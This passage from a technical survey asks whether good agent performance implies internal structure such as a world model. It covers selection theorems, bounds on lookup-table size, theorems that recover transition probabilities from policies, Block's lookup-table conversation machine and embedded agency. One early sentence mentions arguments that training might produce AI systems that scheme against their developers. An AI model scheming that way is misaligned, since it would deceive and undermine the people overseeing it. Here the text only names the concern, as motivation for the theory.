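Bellot and colleagues assumed that the agent acts as if it has a model of the world. Someone who has seen an agent perform well may want to know whether its program actually contains one, because two programs that have behaved alike so far may behave differently in the next situation, depending on how they work.

In the finite model, behaviour alone can't reveal what is inside an agent, because every policy can be implemented by a program that is little more than a lookup table. Researchers have therefore looked for extra conditions, such as a limit on program length or success at many different goals, under which good performance implies something about the program.

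### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant posed the general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth suggests that an answer might take the form of a selection theorem, a proof that all the systems in a broad class that behave in a certain way share a certain structure.

Altair, who led a team on the problem in early 2024, takes agent-like behaviour to mean steering the world towards an outcome it would not otherwise have reached. He considers behaviour more agent-like when the outcome is more specific. His working hypothesis about agent structure is that a planning module uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values selects among those results. He expects many systems to fit this description without being exact utility maximisers.

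Altair is partly motivated by arguments about dangerous AI. People who make these arguments often describe a type of system, such as one that schemes against its developers, and then argue by informal counting that training is likely or unlikely to produce it. A selection theorem could make the counting precise. Altair would be equally pleased with a disproof, meaning a policy that performs well in many environments but has no agent structure.

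The standard counterexample is a lookup table, since a program that only looks up its actions in a table can perform well without a world model, a planner or values. The philosopher Ned Block described a conversing machine of this kind in a thought experiment.

A program can also lack agent structure without being a table. In the copying task, the short program that returns the latest flip performs perfectly, but it doesn't predict anything or compare outcomes. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where following the left wall always leads to the end. He concludes that the class of environments has to be diverse, since otherwise a simple trick may be enough to perform well.

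### Two filters

Altair outlines the kind of theorem he is hoping for:

1. Choose a class of environments that share the same set of states, and a class of policies. The policies here are programs with internal states, because a bare map has no internal structure to measure.
2. Run every policy in every environment up to time T, recording the states the environment passes through.
3. Give each policy a single number for its performance across all these runs.
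4. Discard every policy that performs too far below the ideal, and every policy whose description is longer than some limit.
5. Find a lower bound on the amount of agent structure in the policies that remain.

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. In the copying task with T = 20, for example, a limit of 10,000 bits rules out any program that lists all 1,048,575 actions but allows the 736-bit program that returns the latest flip.

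The last step needs a measure of agent structure, which might be 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. If we knew a machine learning model's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed, the theorem would give a lower bound on its agent structure. A bound of 0 would always be correct but useless. Altair hopes for a bound that approaches 1 as the running time grows, the performance approaches the ideal and the length limit tightens.

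The length limit can't shrink indefinitely, because very short programs all perform badly. It must at least be large enough to allow an ideal agent. Performance also has a maximum, since only finitely many action sequences are possible within T steps. If the required score kept rising, it would eventually exclude every policy, so Altair instead measures how far each policy falls short of the ideal.

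Altair doesn't regard the statement as a conjecture yet because most of its terms are still undefined. He leaves open which environments to include, how to measure performance and, most importantly, how to measure agent structure. He considers expected utility the most natural measure of performance, but using it would not guarantee that the remaining policies maximise the same utility function. Some might pursue a slightly different goal that usually leads to similar results.

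Even with definitions, the hoped-for limit might not exist. The bound might approach 1 only if time, performance and length change in a particular order, or a whole family of policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. Altair lists other theorems that might be true instead, for example that well-performing policies contain a model of their particular environment.

### The smallest possible lookup table

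The length filter works only if lookup tables are long. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood calculates how long they must be. He defines a lookup table as a program that stores a list with a representation of each input and its output, and searches the list when it receives an input.

A table of n input-output pairs has 2n entries. Suppose that m of these are different, and that the i-th of them appears r_i times. The program can save space by storing a short codeword in place of each entry and decoding it when needed. If the i-th codeword has ℓ_i bits, the size of the table is

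L = r₁ℓ₁ + r₂ℓ₂ + … + r_mℓ_m

The codewords can't all be short, because the program must be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses this limit:

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … + 2^(−ℓ_m) ≤ 1

The codewords share a budget of 1. A one-bit codeword uses half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. The smallest table uses the whole budget, because otherwise we could shorten a codeword.

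Shortening the i-th codeword slightly saves space in proportion to r_i and uses up budget in proportion to 2^(−ℓ_i). In the smallest table, the saving per unit of budget must be the same for every codeword, or we could make the table smaller by shifting budget from one to another. So 2^(−ℓ_i) is proportional to r_i. The budget adds up to 1 and the r_i add up to 2n, which gives

2^(−ℓ_i) = r_i/2n, or ℓ_i = log₂(2n/r_i)

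L_min = r₁ log₂(2n/r₁) + … + r_m log₂(2n/r_m)

If all the entries are different, every r_i is 1 and the minimum is 2n log₂(2n) bits. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, so an actual table may be larger.

In Harwood's example, a program seems to add one thousand 0s to the end of any string. Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long. A table of 501 pairs needs at least 9,989 bits, and a table of 502 pairs needs at least 10,011, so if the program gives 502 correct answers, it can't be a lookup table. The inputs must not end in a thousand 0s, because then an input might also appear as an output and the table could be smaller.

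This doesn't prove that the program would be right for every input, since it might compute a different function that agrees on those 502. The bound is also loose, because it counts the codewords but not the code that decodes them. For a hundred pairs of strings, each a billion bits long, the bound is only 1,529 bits, but a decoder that could restore typical strings of that length would need billions of bits.

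### Tables that pass the test

A table can be smaller than this bound if it stores only the actions, in a fixed order, as the program in the fourth section did. For the copying task with T = 10, that program's list takes 1,023 bits. Harwood's minimum for the same 1,023 pairs is about 13,300 bits, because it includes a codeword for each history. A program of 5,000 bits could therefore pass the test and still store an action for every history.

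This program isn't a lookup table under Harwood's definition, because it doesn't store its inputs, but it has no more agent structure than a lookup table. A tester can guard against such programs by choosing inputs at random from a very large set. A list in fixed order would need 2^100 entries to cover every 100-bit input. The tester can't use this method in the finite model with a short horizon, because the set of possible inputs is too small.

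Commenters on Harwood's post pointed out that a program can shrink its inputs before looking them up, for example by taking the remainder after division by some number. One suggested counting only distinct outputs. Harwood agreed that this number limits what we can conclude if we want to rule out a table anywhere in the program. The copying task has only two outputs, so counting them rules out almost nothing.

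In Harwood's view, a program can contain a table without being a lookup table. Suppose a program finds the last digit of a number by arithmetic, then looks up the square of that digit in a table with ten rows. It has a fixed length and gives the right answer for infinitely many inputs, so he would say that it computes the function. A lookup table has a separate row for each input. Another commenter asked whether a program that can only check answers, and tries every possible answer in turn, computes the function or is a lookup table. Harwood replied that a program can't check an answer without somehow calculating the right one, but the commenter had in mind something like solving an equation by trial and error.

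Harwood imagines two AI systems that perform equally well in training, one by computing a strategy and the other by looking it up in a table. They will differ on some input outside the table, so the distinction matters despite the further objection that computing a function is just a very good way to compress its table. People and language models can receive far more inputs than they could store, so a pure table of their size would have to fail somewhere.

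He accepts that if a table covers every possible input, using it differs little from computing the function another way. A complete table for a fixed horizon does cover every possible input, so the difference between the table and the short copying program matters only if the horizon or the set of possible observations might change.

### Loops in robust policies

Altair suggests ruling out lookup tables by making the environment grow until they run out of rows, instead of limiting their length. For policies that finite automata compute, this leads to a theorem about structure.

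The setting is a sequence of finite environments, each containing all the states and goals of the one before. No transition leads from the old states to the new ones. The policy's input is a string that encodes the starting state, the goal and the history so far. An automaton reads this string and outputs the action attached to the automaton state it ends in, much like a finite-state controller. A lookup table here is a finite list of strings, each paired with an action, plus a default action for every other string.

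The policy's performance in an environment is its success probability summed over all pairs of starting state and goal. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows along the sequence. The theorem concerns a policy that is more robust than every constant policy (one that always gives the same action).

1. A lookup table has finitely many rows, and each row specifies a starting state and a goal. The rows therefore mention only finitely many such pairs, say c of them. From every other pair, the policy gives its default action throughout the run. Its performance can exceed that of the constant policy with the same action by at most c, however large the environment becomes.
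2. A policy that is more robust than every constant policy therefore can't be a lookup table. It must give at least two different actions for infinitely many strings each. If only one action had infinitely many strings, we could list the others in a table and make that action the default.
3. An automaton with k states must return to an earlier state while reading any string of k or more symbols. For each of the two actions, it therefore has a loop that it can go round any number of times before moving on to a state with that action.

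The automaton for a lookup table can have a simpler shape. It branches like a tree, then stays in a state with the default action, so its only loop leads to that action. In the robust policy's automaton, loops lead to at least two actions, though the same loop may lead to more than one of them. For example, an automaton that alternates between two states whatever it reads has a single loop through both, unless we count the loop once for each starting point.

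Suppose each starting state displays a sequence of coin flips and the goal is to repeat the last flip. Environment n includes every sequence of 1 to n flips. The table compares an agent that always answers 0, a lookup table that covers sequences of up to nine flips and otherwise answers 0, and the two-state copying controller.

| n | Starting states | Always 0 | Lookup table | Copying controller |
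|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,022 | 511 | 1,022 | 1,022 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 1,023 | 1,534 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 1,048,575 | 1,049,086 | 2,097,150 |

The lookup table's lead over the constant policy stays at 511, while the controller's lead keeps growing. The controller has a loop in state X for repeated 0s and another in state Y for repeated 1s. If we compared only rates of growth and ignored constant factors, the controller would be no more robust than the constant policy, because it does only twice as well. But the proof also works under the weaker condition that the policy's lead over every constant policy grows without limit, and the controller meets this condition.

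The theorem has no consequences for a fixed finite horizon. With a fixed set of histories and goals, there is no rate of growth to compare, and a complete table performs as well as any other program.

Where the theorem applies, it concerns more than the map, since every finite automaton that computes the map must have the loops. But the loops fall far short of agent structure, because the controller that always gives the opposite of the last flip has the same loops.

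### Recovering a world model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about world models in *General agents contain world models*. They recover the environment from a policy and known goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a known environment. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and s′.

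We may learn nothing about these probabilities from a policy for a single goal. For example, policy 001 copies the flip perfectly whether the coin is fair or biased. The theorem therefore concerns an agent that can pursue many goals and receives one as part of its input.

Suppose the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. The agent succeeds if it presses 0 and at most k of the next ten flips land on 1, or if it presses 1 and more than k of them do.

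| k | Chance of at most k 1s | Chance of more than k 1s | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | 1 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 0 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | 0 |

The best first action changes at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. The observer only needs to know what the agent would do first for each value of k, so nobody has to toss the coin.

In the general procedure, the agent repeatedly goes to state s and takes action a, and a success is a transition to s′. Richens and colleagues make four main assumptions:

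- The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the complete state, and it has at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities do not change.
- The agent is deterministic.
- For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The depth of a goal is the largest number of steps the agent may have to complete in order. A goal with m attempts has depth 2m + 1, with one step for the first action and two for each attempt. The number δ is a form of regret. Under these assumptions, the estimate P̂ satisfies

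|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table shows this limit on the error for a transition with probability 0.3.

| Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the less likely option as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. In the coin example, the agent might switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. With more attempts, the proportion of successes tends to be closer to its average, so the range narrows. Even an agent that succeeds at very deep goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must therefore reflect the probabilities accurately, though it can still treat very rare transitions as impossible.

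The theorem is not directly about the finite model, because most of these goals have no deadline. The agent may take any amount of time to return to s between attempts. The coin example requires no return, so a horizon of T = 11 is enough.

### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if every goal concerns only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If all actions have the same effects, every action is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer the probabilities from the policy. The coin is an environment of this kind, so an agent told to make the next flip land on 1 can do no better than act arbitrarily.

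This result also shows the weakness of the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970), according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves only that the regulator follows a deterministic policy. A policy that gave the same action in every state would count as a model, although it would contain no information about the environment.

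### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the coin example, an optimal agent would rather try for two 1s in a row than ten 0s, since 0.3² is 0.09 and 0.7^10 is 0.028. But it would rather try for ten 0s than three 1s, since 0.3³ is 0.027. These two choices place the probability of a 1 between 0.245 and 0.302.

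The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. With 500 steps and goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps, it fell to 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.032 at depth 100. Goals deeper than 100 made little further difference, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents' imperfect knowledge.

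All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked because their average regret was low. It used only the agents' choices, so the experiments show that it can recover a model from behaviour. But these agents already had an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiments don't show that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

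### Is the model in the program?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In the coin example, the observer's estimate depends on 11 entries of the map, one for each value of k from 0 to 10. If we copied those entries into a lookup table, the observer would get the same estimate from it. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell a planner from a table that stores the planner's choices.

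A fixed procedure turns any program for the policy into a set of estimated probabilities, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of those estimates. A complicated environment therefore requires a long program. The program must contain the information in the estimates in some form, but it may have no separate part that represents this information, and it may never use it to predict anything.

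Researchers look for such parts by studying neural networks directly. They build a tool that reads the state of the environment from the network's internal activity, then change that activity and check whether the network acts as if the environment had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that it can be unclear whether the model of the environment was in the network or in the tool. Their own procedure avoids this ambiguity because it uses only the agent's choices, but for the same reason it can't reveal how the program makes those choices.

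### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the theorem's assumptions. It proves that an observer can also recover the probabilities from an agent that makes random choices, provided that δ is below one half. This method of proof requires that condition because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two options would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

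Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. The number of possible goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, because a goal can combine any number of alternatives. A deterministic agent needs to master only goals with two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. The number of these goals grows only exponentially, and with m attempts the error shrinks roughly as (log m)/m, which is faster than 1/√m.

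The extension to agents that see only part of the state is more surprising, because it applies even to an agent that sees nothing. This is possible because the goals still refer to the hidden states. With no deadline, the agent can make its first choice, then move at random and eventually complete all the attempts. Only the first choice requires any knowledge, and the agent may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

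If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden environment. For example, an agent that always receives the same observation can't learn or influence anything those goals refer to. Stating goals in terms of observations is more natural in the finite model, where only observations cross the boundary. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover from an agent with such goals.

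### Average regret

The original theorem requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal up to a certain depth. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over the goals that the procedure uses, and also allows random choices.

The proof treats each goal as a bet between two options whose chances add up to 1. Let m be the difference between the better option's chance and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse option. The agent's regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance, is then

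δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

In the coin example with k = 3, the better option has a 65% chance, so m = 0.15 and δ is about 0.46w. An agent with a regret of 0.05 on this bet chooses the worse option about 11% of the time. If the two options are far apart, an agent with low regret must choose correctly most of the time. Mistakes add little regret when the options are nearly equal, so the agent's choice is then weak evidence about the odds.

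The observer asks the agent about every value of k and estimates the transition probability from how often it chooses the "more than k" option. If δ̄ is the average regret and M is the number of attempts, the average error over all transitions is at most

t/√M + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/M

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) for any γ between 0 and one half. With γ = 0.25, 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.05, the first two terms come to about 0.09.

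More attempts reduce the first term but not the second, so the bound never falls below the average regret. Richens and colleagues can reach any accuracy with deep enough goals because their agent has to do reasonably well at every goal. An agent with low average regret might always bet wrongly on a few transitions, and the observer would get those wrong however deep the goals were.

Like the original theorem, this one concerns the map, because the observer needs only the agent's probability of choosing each option, and a table could store those too. Nayebi also shows that even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

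### What the memory must distinguish

Nayebi considers an agent that sees only part of the state and bets on whether a given event will follow a given sequence of actions. If two histories call for clearly different bets, an agent with low regret can't be in the same memory state after both.

In the single-agent tiger problem, after two sounds from the left, the next sound comes from the left with probability 83%. After two sounds from the right, that probability is 17%. An agent that is in the same memory state after both histories has to bet the same way in each. Whatever odds it uses, it wins half the time on average when it could win 83% of the time, so its average regret is about 40%. Only differences that affect the bets matter. Nayebi observes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes internal states that its goals never test.

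Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for an agent that may be in one of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose two environments require different actions in a state that looks the same in both, and every nearly optimal policy reaches that state with probability at least ρ. Let g be the value an agent loses by taking a wrong action there, let t be the step at which it arrives, and let ε be the most by which its total discounted reward falls short of the best possible. If t is the same in both environments, the agent's memory on arrival must differ between them by at least

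1 − 2ε/(ρ γ^t g)

where γ is now the discount factor. The measure of difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two environments give to any set of memory states.

For example, an agent passes a sign pointing left or right and, two steps after the start, always reaches a junction where it must turn that way. A wrong turn loses 1 point, and γ is 0.9. If the agent comes within 0.1 points of the best possible score, the distance is at least 1 − 0.2/0.81, or about 0.75, so some set of memory states must be at least 75 percentage points more likely after one sign than after the other. The agent could forget the sign if one action were good enough in both environments.

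Yamin and colleagues then ask when an observer could recover the transition probabilities from the memory itself. They show that this is possible, at least approximately, if the memory is enough to predict the value of every action for a suitable set of test goals. Good performance doesn't guarantee this condition, which must hold at every history the agent can reach. If two environments look the same at the start but the same first action has different effects in them, no memory can satisfy the condition for goals that test those effects, because the agent has not yet seen anything that distinguishes the environments.

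We can learn more about the inside of an agent from these results than from recovering probabilities from its choices, because the results constrain its memory states. But they don't rule out a lookup table, since a table-driven agent stores its whole observation history and can therefore distinguish any histories that another memory could. For a deterministic agent, the constraint also follows from the map, because any program that computes the map must be in different memory states after two histories with different continuations.

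## What does the map leave out?

A lookup table and a planner can have the same map, so we can't tell from the map which one an agent uses. Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this difference matters, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system processes information internally. He calls this view psychologism, and his main argument for it concerns a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply.

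### A machine that looks up its replies

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is the computer. Block objects that human judges are unreliable. For example, Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He assumes for the sake of argument that somebody can define "sensible".

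People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team that lists every string in which one side of the conversation is sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types sentence A, the machine searches the list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. If the reply is C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

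In another version, the team chooses one reply to each possible remark and arranges the replies in a tree. This tree is a deterministic policy like the one drawn for the copying task in the second section, except that the environment moves first.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described much the same machine in their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), which Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper. Their machine has "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli" and looks up each response in a "dictionary", taking past history into account. They concluded that it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not our usual concept of it.

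Block's argument has four premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks within a time limit, then anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. For any time limit, there could be a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that fits within it.
3. This machine has the capacity to reply sensibly.
4. This machine isn't intelligent, because it only searches a list.

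It follows that intelligence is not simply this capacity. Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

In the finite model, premises 2 and 3 are easy to accept, because every policy has a program that stores it. The model also fills a gap that Block acknowledges. He wanted two systems that behave in exactly the same way, only one of which is intelligent, but his machine doesn't necessarily behave like any real person. If we model Aunt Bertha's side of an hour's conversation as a policy, there is a table for exactly that policy, whether or not anyone could compile it.

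The argument also extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes deliver black-and-white pictures made of dots. They could still be intelligent, but they could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. A robot with a large enough table could therefore match their behaviour.

Block speaks of a capacity because an intelligent system may not use its intelligence, for example if it believes that acting intelligently is against its interests. A map only specifies what the agent would do. In the copying task, a machine that could copy but always chose to answer 0 would have the same map as a broken machine that could only answer 0.

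### Could anybody build it?

Block estimates how large the machine would be. He starts from George Miller's estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then gives 10^1500 strings. The tree needs only one reply for each series of remarks, so if the other side types 50 of the sentences, it has about 10^750 entries. If the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, as estimated in the fourth section, it would have no room for the replies to the eighth remark.

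*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) makes the physical objection precise. Shieber had earlier used the age of the universe to limit the length of test that a machine could pass by memorising every reply. The 2014 paper lowers that limit by also counting the time needed for communication. The new limit is no more than a few seconds, as Shieber reports in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

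Copeland argues that Turing's practical criterion for thinking has to work only in our world. There is no evidence that Turing meant it as a definition, which would have to hold in every possible world, including one with enormous, fast memories.

Block replies that his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a logically possible counterexample is enough. He also thinks the machine may be physically possible, for example if matter is infinitely divisible and there is no limit on how much information fits in a given space. He suggests that the designers could also restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a small set of trees with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Shieber's calculation concerns machines that store a response to every possible conversation, so it doesn't cover the combination of trees and tricks.

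The two positions are largely compatible. Block's machine shows that good conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. If Shieber is right, a machine that converses well for an hour must use a more compact method than looking up each reply, though it might still use tricks. Shieber also argues that a Turing test can itself reveal the further conditions that critics consider necessary for intelligence.

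### Where the intelligence comes from

Another response is that somebody intelligent had to write the table. Block agrees that the machine's replies show the intelligence of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun beforehand. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence, though the programmers, unlike a person speaking over a radio, never hear the questions.

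He doesn't think this origin explains why the machine is unintelligent. A machine with the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because it would still only search a list. And a machine could have intelligence of its own if its designers had given it general methods for learning and solving problems.

The seventh section showed that a random table is extremely unlikely to perform the copying task perfectly. A perfect table is therefore very strong evidence that it came from some process that tracked the rule, but it is no evidence that the finished program does anything except look up entries.

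Other philosophers hold that only behaviour matters. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who would credit a Martian or a robot with knowledge of a language if it behaved like a speaker, however different its internal mechanisms. Block accepts that very different mechanisms can produce intelligence, and claims only that at least one kind, searching a stored list, does not.

To show that he isn't just redefining "intelligence", Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, using each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until we learn his method, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. A defender of behavioural tests could answer that a game against a single grandmaster would expose Jones, whereas nothing typed within the hour would expose Block's machine. The chess example therefore gives only limited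 support to premise 4, which rests mainly on the intuition that searching a list isn't thinking.

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. Block points out that this adds a condition on internal processing, as psychologism does. He also considers the condition unreliable, because human brains may postpone the explosion only long enough to be useful.

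Block gives another counterexample, a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. The calculation might avoid a combinatorial explosion, but Block thinks the computer still wouldn't be intelligent, though he admits he only sketches an argument for this. This case is less clear than that of the lookup table, because the calculation follows everything that happens in the person's brain.

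### What else can differ

Programs with the same map can differ in ways that matter even if we aren't interested in intelligence. The table compares three programs for the copying task with T = 20. One searches a list of histories in order, another calculates the position of the correct entry, like the program in the fourth section, and the third returns the latest flip.

| Program | Actions stored | Entries read at the last step | Flips it needs at the last step | At step 21 |
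|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches a list | 1,048,575 | about 786,000 on average | 19 | finds no entry |
| Calculates the position | 1,048,575 | 1 | 19 | stops with an error |
| Returns the latest flip | none | none | 1 | copies the flip |

If every entry takes the same time and energy to read, then at the last step the list search uses hundreds of thousands of times as much of both as the program that reads one entry. The map shows a difference in speed only if a program is too slow to answer within a step. Two programs that have the same map on one computer might therefore have different maps on a slower one.

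In a discussion that Copeland quotes, the mathematician Max Newman said that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester computer analyse every possible game of chess, but thousands of millions of years to run it. Turing replied that this time factor would "involve all the real technical difficulty".

The map also specifies no actions beyond its horizon. Block considers the objection that his machine works only because the length of the test is known in advance, whereas people could go on indefinitely. He answers that people die, so no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years. Even if people lived forever, their memories might be finite. If nobody could remember more than 200 years of conversation, a machine might pass by repeating its conversation every thousand years.

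He concedes that people would probably have an unlimited capacity with unlimited memory and attention, and that his machine would not. But to say this, we have to distinguish a person's memory from their ability to use language, and someone who defines intelligence by behaviour can't appeal to such internal parts. Similarly, we have to look at the short copying program's code to predict that it will succeed at step 21.

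### When the world runs the program

The fixed boundary described in the first section rules out embedded agency, in which the agent's program runs inside the world the agent acts on, so that world can affect the program.

The environment can alter the agent's program. If a fault changes the last entry of a table for policy 001, the agent follows 000 from then on. We could still list the actions it ends up taking at each history, but the list would depend on the environment's faults as well as on the agent.

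The world can also copy or inspect the program. The sixth section described predictors that respond to an agent's whole map, and we can represent them by letting the environment depend on the policy. But an inspector who reads the code might reward the short copying program and penalise the table, though the two have the same map. No function of the policy could then give the score.

### Orseau and Ring's model

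In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring move the agent into its environment in stages. They start by combining Russell's bounded optimality with Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives more weight to simple ones. The agent can rewrite itself, because at each step its current program reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the program for the next step.

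| Agent | What runs the program | What determines the next program |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying | A separate computer with limited time and memory | The current program |
| Space-embedded | A separate computer with unlimited power | The environment, after the current program makes a proposal |
| Space-time-embedded | The environment | The environment |

A space-embedded agent's code and memory are in the environment, which can read and change them. The environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory, so the agent doesn't need a separate channel for them. Orseau and Ring note that no agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in all such environments, because for any program, some environment recognises it and gives it no reward while giving every other program the maximum.

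A space-embedded agent still has a private computer that finishes any calculation instantly. To remove it, Orseau and Ring replace the probability that the program produces a given output with the probability that the environment does so when it runs the code. They then merge the running of the code and the environment's response into a single step. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of what has happened before step t is

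V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) [ γ_t u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t) ]

The sum runs over every possible π_t, and ρ gives the probability of each according to the environment. The utility u lies between 0 and 1, and the step weights γ_t add to 1. The designer chooses the initial program π₁ with the highest value V(π₁) among those of at most l bits. Without the length limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. There is no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

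The designer still chooses from a finite set, since there are only 2^(l+1) − 1 strings of at most l bits. But this choice no longer determines the agent's action for every history, because the environment determines the agent's program after the first step. That program may be longer than l bits. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers make a genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the environment.

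A model in which the environment can change an agent's memory can rank programs that have the same map. Suppose an agent in the copying task with T = 2 stores the string 001, and after the first action the environment changes the last digit to 0 with probability 0.2. If the digit changes, the agent fails when the coin lands on 1, so it succeeds 90% of the time overall. Another program stores three copies of the last digit and uses the majority value. If each copy changes independently with probability 0.2 and the rest of the code is safe, at least two copies survive 89.6% of the time, and the agent succeeds 94.8% of the time. Both programs follow policy 001 when the environment doesn't change their memory.

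Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The designer sets the cells in one small square, and the agent earns utility as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn to avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear.

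The model leaves open which part of the world counts as the agent and what it means for an agent to die. It also requires a good estimate of ρ, the laws of the world that runs the agent. Orseau and Ring say we know far too little about these laws.

### Predicting a universe that contains the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use embedded agency to study agents that predict one another. Their agent considers many possible "universes". A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its percepts, which are its observations and rewards:

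- λ(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h.
- λ(e | h, a) is the probability that percept e follows.

The agent assigns a weight to each universe and updates the weights after each percept and each of its own actions. Its self-model is the weighted average of the action probabilities, and its model of the environment is the weighted average of the percept probabilities. Its own behaviour can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that resemble it.

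Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and its percept reveals the other player's action. The agent gives weight 0.4 to a universe in which both players cooperate, 0.4 to one in which both defect, and 0.2 to one in which each player tosses a coin. If the agent cooperates, it rules out the universe in which both defect, and the probability that the other player cooperates rises from 50% to 90%. If the agent defects, that probability falls to 10%.

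| Action | Expected points, updating on the action | Expected points, without updating on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Defect | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |

Meulemans and colleagues use the first calculation, which follows evidential decision theory, so their agent cooperates. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's action doesn't affect the other player's. The argument for cooperating depends on whether the weights are justified. Meulemans and colleagues argue that universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions, because the same code can describe several agents. A preference for simple hypotheses, they argue, therefore favours such universes.

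The coin-tossing universe also ensures that each action is possible in at least one universe. If every universe ruled out a particular action, the agent would have no prediction for what followed it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent's combined model to give every history and action a positive probability.

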